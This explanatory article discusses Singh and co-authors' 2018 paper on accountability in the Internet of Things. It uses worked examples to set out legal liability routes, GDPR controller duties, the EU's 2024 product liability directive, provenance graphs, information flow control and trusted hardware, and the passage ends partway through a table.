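# "Accountability in the IoT: Systems, Law, and Ways Forward" by Jatinder Singh and co-authors

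## What is the article, and what does it mean by accountability?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices that sense or act on the world and exchange data over networks. Thermostats, door cameras, cars and street lights can all be part of it. These devices rarely work alone. One company might make the device, another store its data, and a third run the software that interprets the data, and the result may trigger a machine that somebody else owns. If this causes harm, someone has to work out which of these parties should answer for it.

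"Accountability in the IoT: Systems, Law, and Ways Forward" took up that problem in a twelve-page article in the July 2018 issue of the magazine *IEEE Computer*. Three of its five authors, Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Jon Crowcroft, worked in computer science at the University of Cambridge. The other two, Christopher Millard and Chris Reed, are lawyers at Queen Mary University of London. Microsoft and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, paid for the work. Microsoft has a stake in how the law divides blame between device makers and cloud providers because it sells cloud services, on which many connected devices depend.

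"Accountability in the IoT" is an overview that makes an argument and reports no experiment. Singh and co-authors start with how IoT systems combine into larger ones, outline the legal context, and then point to technical directions that might help. Their opening premise is that the IoT will not reach its full potential without accountability, partly because people must be willing to adopt and accept it, and partly because someone must ensure that the technology is and remains fit for purpose. The claim about adoption is an empirical guess that may well be right, but an overview cannot settle it.

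Singh leads a research group on compliant and accountable systems, which now works across Cambridge and a German research centre, according to the University of Cambridge's page on Singh. Two later papers from the group, *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) and *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021), cite the article for particular claims and extend its argument.

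### One house, several companies

Take a house whose windows open by themselves.

1. A thermometer on the wall measures the temperature and sends the reading to the cloud. A device that measures something in this way is a sensor.
2. A machine learning model, running on a cloud company's computers, combines the reading with a weather forecast and predicts that the room will overheat.
3. Home-management software receives the prediction and decides to open a window.
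4. The software sends a command to a motor, and the motor moves the window. A device that acts on the physical world at a command is an actuator.

Norval and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which weather forecasts, temperature sensors and traffic reports feed software that runs a home's thermostat, windows and alarm clocks. Each part can belong to a different organisation. Engineers call this a system of systems, meaning separately built and run systems that exchange data to deliver a function together.

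There can be more parties than links. Eyers, Millard and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Accountable Systems* that services are also built on top of one another. A company's application may run on a platform rented from a second firm, which rents its machines from Amazon, and most householders know nothing about these layers.

Suppose the thermometer hangs in direct winter sun and reads 35 degrees. The model predicts overheating, so the software opens the window. Nobody is home, and by the next morning a pipe has frozen and burst. The model, the software and the motor all worked as designed. Norval and colleagues cite the 2018 article for this kind of case, in which one faulty sensor sets off a cascade of effects that is hard to trace back to it because the damage appears later and somewhere else.

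Logs and provenance records would both help an investigator here. A log is a time-ordered record of what a system did, so the motor's log would show when the window opened and on whose command. Provenance is a record of where data came from, how it was processed and where it went, so the investigator could use it to trace the command back through the software and the model to the thermometer. The difference matters in a system of systems because a log usually covers only the system that keeps it. *Decision Provenance* likens tracing data to tracking goods through a supply chain, and proposes recording both the inputs to a decision and its effects.

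Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the simplest version of the house example, the home-management company is the controller and the cloud company is its processor. Norval and colleagues, however, expect that those who operate the various parts of an IoT system would typically be controllers under the GDPR, so several organisations would have a controller's duties at once.

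### Three groups of concern

According to Singh and colleagues, the "physical, pervasive and autonomous nature of the IoT" raises accountability problems of its own. They sort these problems into three groups: safety and security, privacy and surveillance, and governance and responsibility. Each adjective roughly matches one group, though it also bears on others.

Safety and security concerns come mostly from the physical side of the IoT. An error that reaches an actuator can injure someone. Norval and colleagues cite the article for the point that actuators can appear anywhere in these systems, so harm may raise questions of civil liability or criminal responsibility. Security failures can also have physical consequences, since an intruder who takes over the window motor has a way into the house. Autonomy makes both problems worse because the system may open the window during a frost that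 a person opening it by hand would have noticed.

The devices raise privacy and surveillance concerns because they are so widespread. Sensors in cities produce large amounts of data that can be linked to identifiable people, and sensors for the home, health and lifestyle produce sensitive data, as Eyers and colleagues observe. People can also use the data in ways nobody planned when the device was installed. In an example from Norval and colleagues, a temperature sensor that a building's designers installed for climate control ends up affecting health wearables. Visitors to such a building never agreed to this use, and the firm that fitted the sensor may not know about the wearables.

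Governance and responsibility are a concern because IoT systems act autonomously and involve many parties. *Decision Provenance* cites the article on two features of the IoT: combining parts can produce functions that no single party designed, and systems can rearrange their connections while they run. A design document written before the house was wired may therefore show little about what was connected on the night the pipe burst. Norval and colleagues also cite the article for the broader claim that complexity, opacity, interconnection and modular construction all hinder accountability.

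The governance problem seems the least specific to the IoT. *Decision Provenance* gives the example of an ordinary mobile app, whose users' data may pass to the app's provider and on to a payment processor. This involves much the same mix of parties, without any sensors or motors. Privacy is an intermediate case, since websites track people too, although a person can close a website more easily than leave a monitored street. The case for treating the IoT separately is strongest on safety, where a chain of data exchanges ends in physical movement.

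### Who answers, and to whom

The authors and their group use "accountability" to mean settling who is responsible for an event, who owes an explanation or a remedy, and to whom. In *Decision Provenance*, the accountable party is a person or an organisation, which may have to answer for its own conduct and for that of any staff, contractors or machines it controls. A machine is therefore never accountable itself. On this view, it makes no sense to blame the model for the burst pipe, but it may make sense to blame the company that offered the model or the one that chose to rely on it.

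Who is owed an explanation depends on the setting. The home-management company might owe one to the householder, a regulator, a court, or another company in the chain. The duty might come from a statute, a contract, or the general law on liability for harm.

*Decision Provenance*, citing the article, adds that accountability at the technical level rests on transparency and control. Transparency means making information about a system and the organisations behind it available to those who need to judge it. Control means being able to constrain the system, step in, or put something right.

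Including control widens the idea of accountability considerably. A rule in the home-management software against opening windows during a frost would be a form of control. It would have saved the pipe, but it would not help anyone decide who should pay if the pipe burst anyway. Records can support both prevention and answerability, but a tool can be good for one and useless for the other. *Decision Provenance* acknowledges this by distinguishing the "more formal aspects of holding one to account" from broader notions that include compliance, oversight and users' own choices.

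Rolf Weber, of the law faculty at the University of Zurich, had earlier used the same title for a different subject. Weber (2011), *Accountability in the Internet of Things*, is about the bodies that govern the IoT. Weber wrote when the technology was still taking shape and wanted a stable legal framework that businesses could rely on. Another paper by Weber, also called *Accountability in the Internet of Things*, lists what such a framework would need: standards for measuring the governing bodies, information that reaches the people affected, and sanctions for failure. Weber considered having an international legislator supervise the framework, perhaps a committee within the World Trade Organization or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

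The two senses of accountability partly overlap. Weber defines accountability in general as one person's obligation to explain and justify their actions to another, which Singh and co-authors could accept. Weber also borrows from earlier legal writing a distinction between "explanatory" accountability, the duty to answer questions, and "amendatory" accountability, the duty to make amends. This is close to the pairing of explanation and remedy in "Accountability in the IoT". Weber even counts customers' claims for compensation from suppliers among the challenges. But the two start from different places. In the example of the house, Singh and co-authors start with the burst pipe, while Weber would start with whoever sets the common rules for such devices and ask how the public can hold that body to its task.

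### Why publishing code is seldom the point

Singh and co-authors hold that legal transparency usually requires something other than opening up a system's code. Both companion papers cite the article for the point that it tends to involve showing which entities took part, broadly what is happening to the data or what the systems are doing, and what risks come with using them. Norval and colleagues, again citing the article, add that the information needed to meet legal duties is more likely to concern organisational processes, data flows, and what happened, when, why and with what effect.

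In the house example, an expert with the model's code could explain how a reading of 35 degrees became a prediction of overheating. But the expert could not learn from the code that the thermometer hung in the sun, that another company used the prediction to drive a motor, or which contract connected the two. The code also wouldn't show who decided to wire the system that way, which a court or regulator generally needs to know.

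The GDPR's list of records supports the same point. According to Norval and colleagues' summary, the records a controller should keep include the purposes of its processing, the kinds of people and data involved, the kinds of recipients, and a general description of its security measures. A company could keep all of these records without showing anyone its code.

"Seldom" is the right word, though, because opening up the internal workings will help in some cases, as Norval and colleagues concede. If the thermometer had been accurate and the model had turned a reading of 12 degrees into a prediction of overheating, investigators would have to examine the model's internal workings. In *Decision Provenance*, investigators first trace the chain to find the component at fault, then examine that component closely. This order seems sensible for a system with many owners, where an investigator who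 began with code would not know whose code to ask for.

### Spring 2018

The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, and the article had passed peer review by 13 June. The regulation requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and regulators can fine them up to €20 million or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever is greater. A company in a chain like the one in the house now had a practical reason to be able to show where data had come from and where it had gone.

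Other researchers were working on the same question. Urquhart, a research fellow in information technology law, and colleagues examined how design recommendations for the IoT had adopted the GDPR's notion of accountability. They also noted that the "connected home" was then at the peak of inflated expectations in the consultancy Gartner's yearly chart of technology hype. In *Building accountability into the Internet of Things*, Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues focused more narrowly than Singh's group on accountability to the individuals whose data the devices handle, and proposed a model for it called the IoT Databox.

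Singh and Millard had also just run a week-long seminar on accountable systems, held from 29 April to 4 May 2018 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Their co-organisers were David Eyers of the University of Otago and Margo Seltzer of Harvard, and Crowcroft and Cobbe took part. The organisers wanted to set research directions, explore the developing legal requirements and look at ways to give users more power. Above all, they wanted each profession to learn from the other: "technologists should be legally-aware and lawyers should be technology-aware", as Eyers and colleagues put it. They feared that uncertainty about how to comply would deter new technology, raise costs, provoke badly aimed policy and erode public trust. This concern is close to the article's premise about adoption.

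One working group at the seminar, which included Millard, asked who could or should be accountable for a camera that opens a front door when it recognises a face, such as a delivery worker's. It listed fourteen parties, including the hardware maker, software developer, cloud provider, installer and householder, as well as standards bodies, research ethics boards, courts, and the people who teach designers. The group included them on three grounds: what they knew, what they controlled and how close they were to the system. It found no single measure that would make the whole arrangement accountable.

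## Why is it hard to say who is legally responsible when connected systems fail?

Suppose a householder has registered a courier's face with the seminar group's door camera so that parcels can go in the hall. One evening the system mistakes a stranger for the courier and unlocks the door. The stranger steals a laptop and, on the way out, knocks over the householder's visiting aunt, who breaks her wrist. The police never find the thief, so the householder and the aunt seek compensation from the companies behind the camera.

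### What nobody can see

"Accountability in the IoT: Systems, Law, and Ways Forward" gives two reasons why legal responsibility is hard to assign when connected systems fail. Nobody can see the data flows across all the systems, so it is hard to tell where, and with whom, a problem began. Outsiders also cannot see into each organisation's systems and working practices, so it is hard to tell whether the organisation met its legal obligations.

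The gaps require different evidence. A record of data flows might show that the camera sent an image to a cloud company's face recognition service, that the service returned a match score of 84, and that a door-control app unlocked the door because the score was above 80. It would not show whether the cloud company had tested its service on badly lit faces or ignored complaints about it. Inspecting the cloud company could reveal that, but the effort would be wasted if the fault lay in the app.

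Information also gets lost when data passes from one organisation to another. Norval and colleagues write that the recipient may never learn about biases, sampling errors or restrictions on use. The app's developer may receive the score of 84 without knowing that the service does badly on faces lit from behind. The damage then turns up far from its source, as with the sunlit thermometer and the burst pipe.

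A system can fail even when none of its parts is faulty. Systems with many components can show emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that examining each component separately does not explain. Say the cloud company retrains its model, and the new version makes fewer mistakes overall but gives everyone slightly higher scores. The app still unlocks at a score of 80, a cut-off its developer chose for the old version. The model and the app each pass their own tests, but together they let in a stranger. An engineer with both version histories could quickly explain the failure, but the histories belong to two companies, and neither has much reason to share its history with the aunt.

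### Fourteen candidates for one break-in

Eyers and colleagues print the seminar group's fourteen candidates without a ranking for any particular failure. Applied to the break-in, the group's criteria of knowledge, control and proximity give roughly this result:

| Candidate | Knowledge of the risk | Control over the opening | Proximity to the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educators of designers and the public | General | None | Remote |
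| Research ethics boards | Some, if they reviewed the design | Slight, before launch | Remote |
| Standards bodies | General | Indirect | Remote |
| Regulators setting norms | General | Indirect | Remote |
| Designers | High | High before sale | Medium |
| Hardware manufacturers | High for the lens, low for the matching | Medium | Medium |
| Software developers | High for the unlocking rule | High, through updates | Medium |
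| Cloud providers | High for error rates | High while the service runs | Medium |
| Connectivity providers | Low | Low | Remote |
| Social media platforms | Low | Low | Remote |
| Installers | High for the camera's position | High on the day, none later | Medium |
| End-users | Low for error rates | High, if they can turn off automatic opening | High |
| Regulators enforcing the rules | Low before a complaint | Only afterwards | Remote |
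| Courts | None before a claim | Only afterwards | Remote |

Eight of the fourteen are easy to rule out as defendants over one burglary, though some of them, such as the courts, matter because they hold others to account. Among the other six, the criteria point to different defendants. The householder was closest and might have turned off automatic opening, but knew least about how often the matching fails. The cloud company knew most about the failure rate but may never have heard of this door.

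The group asked whether these were the right benchmarks, whether accountability could shift while a system runs, and how any of this related to legal liability. It also questioned whether it was reasonable to hold the maker of the camera's motion sensor responsible.

The list of fourteen also leaves out a retailer and a system integrator, the party that makes the parts work together. The group brought in both later, when it worked out specific responsibilities. If the mismatch between the new scores and the old cut-off caused the failure, the integrator, if there was one, looks like the best candidate for responsibility. The group also suggested that designers should leave automatic opening off by default, which would probably have kept the stranger out.

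### Contract, negligence and defective products

In court, the claimant has to fit the facts into a recognised kind of claim, and each kind requires different proof. The details vary by country, but the main difficulties recur. Millard, Hon and Singh (2017) had already addressed the legal relationships in such systems in *Internet of Things Ecosystems*, including contracts, consumer protection and insurance.

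A claimant who sues in contract must show that the defendant made a binding promise and caused a loss by breaking it. The householder has a contract with the shop and probably one with the app company, but perhaps none with the cloud company. The aunt has no contract with any of these companies. Even the app company may have promised only to supply an app, without promising how accurately another company's service would recognise faces.

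To sue for **negligence**, the aunt needs no contract, but she must show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. Proving the breach depends on what happened inside the company, and proving causation depends on the data flows, so both gaps affect her claim. With the mismatched scores, the cloud company can blame the developer for not retesting the app, and the developer can blame the cloud company for changing the scores. A court can order each side to produce documents, but the aunt must first work out whom to sue.

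Under **product liability**, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but in many cases doesn't have to prove carelessness. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings (Crootof, 2019, *The Internet of Torts*), and companies cannot escape such claims by contract. People who never bought the product can also sue, so this looks like the aunt's best route.

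She would struggle to identify a defective product. The camera took a clear picture and the lock worked. The face recognition is a service, and American courts have not traditionally treated software as a product. Crootof adds that the tests for a design defect assume a fixed design, but a company can alter a connected device after selling it. In *Contracting for the 'Internet of Things'*, a study of the contracts around Nest home devices, Noto La Diega and Walden (2016) had concluded that lawmakers should consider redefining "product", because hardware, software, data and service are so often impossible to separate.

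### Data protection law

Face recognition uses personal data, so the GDPR offers a fourth route. The claimant must prove that someone infringed the regulation and that the infringement caused damage. Controllers bear the main duties, and organisations that jointly decide why and how to use the data are joint controllers. Each can be liable for all of the damage, so the claimant does not have to divide the blame among them.

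European regulators and the EU's Court of Justice have differed on when separate companies become joint controllers. Chen, Edwards and colleagues, in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?*, find that the regulators looked mainly for an agreement between the parties. In a 2010 opinion, the regulators said that cooperation alone was not enough and that companies in a chain could each be the sole controller of their own part. The court has gone further and accepted that a technical set-up can be enough. Its 2019 *Fashion ID* judgment concerned a clothing retailer that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. An app company that builds someone else's face recognition into its product could be in a similar position.

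The householder might be a controller too. The GDPR exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, but the court reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man put up a camera to protect his family home after attacks on it. The court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera also recorded the public footpath. The owner of a door camera that scans passers-by could therefore become a defendant rather than a claimant.

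Chen and colleagues describe Defence Against Dark Artefacts, a research project developing software that monitors home network traffic and flags devices that behave abnormally. The software has to analyse device data, some of it personal, so the people who build or install it might become joint controllers. Chen and colleagues worry that this burden could put people off tools that would make their homes safer. They think dividing duties according to each controller's role would help, but only to some degree.

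The GDPR also exempts a controller or processor from liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage (Article 82(3)). Norval and colleagues give the example of a controller that can show its processor acted unlawfully. That may be too generous, since a controller that picked a careless processor or gave it poor instructions would struggle to meet such strict wording. Because the burden of proof is on the company, one that kept no records may be unable to clear itself even if it did nothing wrong.

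Data protection law does not fit the break-in well. Poor face matching might infringe the GDPR's requirements on accuracy or security, but the claimant would still have to persuade a court that the infringement caused a theft or a broken wrist. A neighbour whose face the camera scanned every morning without a lawful basis may have a more straightforward claim under the GDPR than the aunt.

### When the facts are known and the claim still fails

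Crootof's article suggests that claimants could still lose even if the records were perfect and everyone agreed on what happened. It examines American law on companies that deliberately alter or disable devices remotely, such as a lender that stops a car from starting days after a missed payment. It is usually clear who did it in such cases, so they are a good test of what a claimant can achieve with evidence alone.

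Contract terms can limit a company's liability. Crootof found that Amazon's terms for its Alexa assistant capped liability at $50, and that Nest's capped it at twice what the customer had paid. Only three American states refuse outright to enforce clauses that limit liability for future physical injury. The commercial code that the states use creates a presumption against such clauses when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is to property.

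It may also be unclear what duty the company owed. Crootof expects courts to reason by analogy because there are no settled rules for connected devices, and the choice of analogy can decide the case. If the company is like a repossession agent, it owes its customers almost nothing. If it is like a utility, it must give reasonable notice before cutting off a service, but only to its own customers. Comparing it to a landlord would help the aunt most, because landlords must take reasonable steps against foreseeable crime.

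The thief's role also complicates liability, because courts sometimes treat a criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation. In *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Company* (2003), a woman's car failed in a remote area, where a man found and murdered her, and the court dismissed her parents' claim against the carmaker. In *Addis v. Steele* (1995), by contrast, an inn was liable for injuries in an arsonist's fire, because the lack of an escape route made such injuries foreseeable. The aunt's case seems closer to the inn's, since a front door lock is meant to keep intruders out. But Crootof warns that judges tend to blame whoever was nearest in time and place, and to overlook decisions that a company made at a distance.

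This is a serious objection to any remedy that relies mainly on evidence, although its force varies by country. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops traders from using consumer contracts to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Besides establishing the sequence of events, evidence can bear on duty and causation, since records of earlier false matches would help the aunt show that the company could have foreseen this one. But a judge could not use those records to decide whether a $50 cap is binding, or how many false matches a careful company may tolerate. In *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, a shorter piece, Crootof proposes changing the law to add a new claim for "service defects", duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer, and a causation test that weighs how foreseeable the harm was against how grave it was likely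 to be.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes several of these answers. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A digital service also counts as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, as with the camera's face recognition. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Manufacturers stay responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control.

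The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies when a product obviously malfunctions during normal use, or breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

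This is a large improvement for the aunt. She could sue the camera's manufacturer without first working out which component failed, no contract term could limit her claim, and the thief's part in the injury would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The householder may fare worse than the aunt, because the directive covers property that is damaged or destroyed, and the laptop was stolen.

Even so, a company can disclose only the evidence it has kept. And when householders connect separate products themselves, as in the house with the self-opening windows, the whole system may have no manufacturer, so the claimant must again trace the fault from one company to the next.

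None of this helps anyone yet, because the rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A camera sold in November 2026 would still fall under the 1985 rules. The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses that deadline, claimants there cannot simply rely on the directive against a private company, because EU directives bind states.

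In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including negligence, where an AI system was involved. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The product rules compensate only individuals, so a small firm whose office door opened to the same stranger would still have to prove negligence under national law.

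## How would records, compliance tools and contracts help?

After the pipe bursts in the house with the self-opening windows, the householder wants to know what happened and how to stop it happening again. Technical accountability rests on transparency, which meets the first need, and control, which meets the second. Logs, provenance records and the documents that the GDPR requires provide transparency, while a rule against opening windows in a frost provides control. Software that checks every exchange of data against a rule can provide both, because it can also record the outcome. Trusted hardware and distributed ledgers are meant to give outsiders a reason to believe the records. A contract can oblige a supplier to provide any of these.

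### What a useful log entry holds

The window motor's log might contain only "window opened, 14:04". That is enough for an engineer servicing the motor, but it doesn't help anyone work out why the window opened.

For the face-recognition door that let in a thief, a better entry might show that at 19:42 the door-control app received a match score of 84 from version 12 of the cloud company's model. It would also show that the app applied a cut-off of 80, which the developer had chosen for version 11, and sent the lock an unlock command. An investigator would notice the mismatched versions straight away.

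When organisations share data, *Decision Provenance* recommends that each record when they shared it, who sent and received it, the basis for sharing it, and any conditions on its use, such as a ban on using it for advertising.

Refusals are worth recording too. Pasquier, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *CamFlow*, describe a cloud system that logs both attempted and completed data transfers. At the front door, five failed matches in ten minutes would suggest that someone unauthorised was trying to get in. The log need not contain the photographs, though. Norval and colleagues expect records to describe how systems handled personal data without copying the data itself, because copying it would create another privacy problem.

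Even good entries in separate logs can leave the cause unclear. Pasquier, Eyers and Bacon (2019) point out in *Personal Data and the Internet of Things* that ordinary logs often don't record which event caused which in a system spread over many machines. If the cloud company logged a prediction at 14:03 and the motor moved at 14:04, the prediction may have caused the movement, or someone may have pressed a button.

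### Provenance as a graph

Provenance records deal with this by storing the links between events. They are usually directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by arrows, where following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. *Data provenance to audit compliance with privacy policy*, by Pasquier, Singh and colleagues, follows a published web standard with three kinds of node: items of data, processes that transform data, and the people or organisations responsible. Each arrow marks a dependency, and the graph has no loops because a thing can depend only on what came before it. For example, when the open window cools the room, the next temperature reading is a new node.

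The house might produce the five nodes below. In the standard, each responsible party has its own node, but here a column lists them to keep the example small.

| Node | Kind | Responsible party | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reading of 35 degrees | Data | Thermometer company | No earlier record |
| B. Run of the prediction model | Process | Cloud company | A |
| C. Prediction that the room will overheat | Data | Cloud company | B |
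| D. Opening of the window | Process | Home-management company | C |
| E. Shutdown of the boiler | Process | Heating company | C |

An investigator can work backwards from the window (D) through the prediction and the model run to the reading of 35 degrees, which looks suspicious for a living room in winter. Working forwards from that reading, the investigator reaches the window again but also the boiler, which the householder might never have thought to ask about. The heating company had acted on the same bad prediction, and a cold boiler may have done as much as the open window to freeze the pipe.

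Now suppose the cloud company kept no records, so nobody has B or the cloud company's copy of C. The home-management company can still show that it received a prediction, but the backward trace stops there. Nobody can show which reading went into the prediction, and the thermometer company can point out that the model also used a weather forecast. The forward trace stops at the cloud company, so it doesn't reach the boiler unless the heating company kept its own records and someone asks for them. Investigators can at least tell from the gap that they should question the cloud company.

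In some graphs, each file or program has a single node no matter how often it is used. A path through such a graph shows only that data could have travelled that way, so *CamFlow* also numbers the events in order. Suppose medical records turn up in a research database that two programs had access to. If one program read the records only after its last write to the database, that program cannot have leaked them.

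A missing route can also be evidence. In an example Pasquier and colleagues take from earlier research, a computer tries to guess a number a player has typed. If the graph shows no route between the player's input and the computer's guess, the computer did not cheat. *CamFlow* applies the same logic to a legal rule that companies must anonymise European personal data before sending it to the United States. An auditor can search the graph for any route from European data to an American system that bypasses the anonymisation process, though this search cannot show whether the anonymisation was effective.

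There are two main ways to capture provenance. An operating system can record every file and message that programs exchange, without help from the programs' developers, but the record may show only that a program read a file, not that the file held a weather forecast. Developers can also write programs that log their own actions, which gives more meaningful records but covers only what the developers thought to include. *Decision Provenance* predicts that most systems will need both, plus notes that people enter by hand, because software can't detect an employee's reasons.

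Companies may not want outsiders to see all this detail. Pasquier and colleagues suggest that a shared graph could show an entire workplace as one node, which an investigator could expand if necessary. An outsider would still see what went into the workplace and what came out.

### Decision provenance

Decision provenance applies these methods to everything that leads up to or follows from a decision. The records can serve as evidence in an investigation, and designers and running systems can use them too.

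While designing the face-recognition model, its builders could check where their training photographs came from and notice that few show faces lit from behind. While the system runs, software could stop a model from processing data from a source unlike that of its training data. It could also withhold a person's data from a fully automated decision unless that person had agreed to one. Similarly, the app could have checked which version of the model produced a score and left the front door locked if the developer hadn't yet tested that version.

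The records can clear a company in an investigation as well as implicate it. Users could benefit before anything goes wrong, for example by getting an alert when a service starts sending their data to a new advertising network. Singh and colleagues present all this as a concept that needs more research, and they did not test whether it improves accountability in practice.

### Rules that travel with the data

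Compliance tooling checks or enforces legal and contractual rules while a system runs. In *Policy-driven middleware for a legally-compliant Internet of Things*, Singh, Pasquier and colleagues propose putting the checks in middleware, the software that carries messages between components. Device makers would then not have to build every possible rule into every device.

The proposal relies on information flow control, which dates back to military computer systems of the 1970s. Ordinary access control decides who may open a file but has no hold over what happens to the contents afterwards. Information flow control attaches tags to data and checks them each time the data moves. *Policy-driven middleware* illustrates this with two patients, Ann and Zeb, whom a hospital monitors at home:

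1. The hospital attaches tags to Ann's sensors. The secrecy tags "medical" and "ann" limit where the data can go. The integrity tags "hosp-dev" and "consent" vouch for its origin: a hospital device and a patient who has agreed.
2. A sensor tries to send a reading to the program that analyses Ann's data. The middleware checks that the receiver has all of the sender's secrecy tags, and that the sender has all of the integrity tags the receiver demands. In symbols, data may flow from A to B only if S(A) ⊆ S(B) and I(B) ⊆ I(A), where S stands for the secrecy tags and I for the integrity tags.
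3. Ann's reading passes both tests, so the middleware delivers it. Zeb uses a non-standard device. If a reading from it heads for Ann's analyser, the middleware blocks it, because the analyser lacks the tag "zeb" and the device lacks "hosp-dev".
4. The middleware logs the attempt in either case, so the hospital can report it or look into it.

Zeb's readings can't reach Zeb's own analyser either, because of the device they come from. A trusted program therefore converts them to the hospital's format and changes their tags. Another trusted program anonymises patients' data before a ward manager sees the statistics. The system depends heavily on these programs, because if the anonymisation is weak, the data leaks even though every check succeeds.

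Blocking is sometimes the wrong response. If Ann's analyser detects an emergency, a separate program can connect the sensors to an emergency doctor and make them take readings more often. Pasquier and colleagues argue that checking afterwards suits places such as hospitals, which trust their staff and hold them strictly accountable. A doctor can override the normal rule to treat an unconscious patient, and an auditor can later review whether the override was justified.

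Tags could also protect actuators. The window motor might accept only commands that trace back to an approved thermometer. That would block commands based on an intruder's fake reading, but it wouldn't have saved the pipe, because the thermometer was genuine and someone had hung it in the sun. The home-management software would also have needed a rule about frost.

Somebody has to translate the law into such rules, and Pasquier and colleagues regard some mismatch between the two as inevitable. They suggest comparing what the law requires, what the software permits and what the provenance records show happened. The operator could use any discrepancy to identify which rule to rewrite.

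Pasquier and colleagues have built a working version of this technology, CamFlow, for the Linux operating system, and ran ordinary web applications on it without changing them. But everyone using CamFlow trusts one cloud provider to enforce the rules, and a house full of devices from different companies has no single party trusted to do that.

### The IoT Databox

The IoT Databox avoids part of this problem by keeping the processing in the home. Companies supply apps that run on a small computer in the house, analyse the data there and send out only the results that the householder has agreed to share. Information flow control, by contrast, lets the data travel with the rules attached to it.

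Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Internet of Things*, call accountability to individuals "external", in contrast to the internal procedures a company uses to check its own compliance. They argue that external accountability depends on making visible both what connected devices do out of sight and the social arrangements around them.

In the house example, the prediction model could run on the box, so the temperature readings would never reach the cloud company. One log could cover everything from the thermometer to the motor, which would make the investigation far easier. However, the model would still have used the misleading reading from the sunlit thermometer. The design also suits a home better than a city street, where no one person can consent for everyone who walks past.

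### Why should anyone believe the records?

A company can edit its own logs, and the company at fault has the most reason to do so. One response is trusted hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software on a machine. Someone elsewhere can then compare that hash with the one they expect. *CamFlow* describes an arrangement in which a customer could audit the software that enforces the rules, then use the chip to confirm that the cloud provider is running that exact version. Their contract could treat any difference as a breach.

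Two other technologies protect software while it runs. Intel's SGX shields part of a program from the operating system, and ARM's TrustZone divides a processor into a secure part and an ordinary part. Pasquier and colleagues report that researchers have used SGX to protect provenance records, and Trusted Platform Modules to protect the software that captures them. They add that many IoT devices may lack such hardware.

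A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, spreads copies of the records among several parties. Each new block of entries includes a hash of the previous block, so if a company changed an old entry, its copy would no longer match the others. Pasquier and colleagues doubt that blockchains can handle the volume of provenance data. Neither a ledger nor a chip can correct a false entry, so either would preserve the false reading of 35 degrees.

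### Contracts and the GDPR's documents

These tools help only if companies use them, which legal duties can require. Norval and colleagues suggest that companies could use contracts to require their suppliers to record their data flows and working practices. Each company in the supply chain would have to pass these terms on to its own suppliers. The home-management company can bind the cloud company, for example, but only the cloud company can bind the firm that rents it machines. A large cloud provider may also refuse to negotiate with a small app developer.

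*Decision Provenance* suggests that suppliers, too, could insist on seeing how others use their services. The cloud company behind the face recognition might then have learned that its scores were being used to unlock front doors, and warned the app's developer before changing the model.

"Sticky policies" attach a contract to data. The owner encrypts the data, and a recipient gets the key only after agreeing to the owner's conditions. Pasquier and colleagues object that the system cannot blacklist a recipient for breaking the agreement until somebody detects the breach.

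The GDPR imposes duties on those who handle personal data, regardless of their contracts. Before starting work that is likely to be risky, a controller must assess the dangers to the people concerned and plan how to reduce them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. In many cases, controllers and processors must also keep written records of their processing. People can ask for copies of their data and sometimes have it deleted, and a company will find it difficult to meet these requests if it doesn't know where the data went.

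The GDPR also lets others check compliance. A contract between a controller and a processor must allow the controller to audit the processor. Regulators can inspect systems and demand records, and the controller must be able to show that it complies. Norval and colleagues point out that good records would also show whether a company introduced the safeguards it promised in its risk assessment.

These duties would help less with the burst pipe. The GDPR's standard records could show that the home-management company sends temperature data to cloud providers, but not which reading opened the window at 14:04. The investigator needs logs or provenance to find that out, and a contract can specify these in more detail than the GDPR does. Contracts can also cover data that isn't personal, such as a count of cars on a street.

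### A pedestrian, a dark street and a late ambulance

Norval and colleagues bring these records together in a fictional case. A car hits a pedestrian at traffic lights on the way to a sporting event, and the ambulance takes a very long time to arrive. CarNet made the car, and CloudVision supplied the model that recognises objects on the road. SmartLight runs the street lights, CloudMap provides traffic information, and EmergenSolutions decides where ambulances wait. A regulator orders an investigation. The scenario is favourable because every company has useful records and hands them over.

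| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
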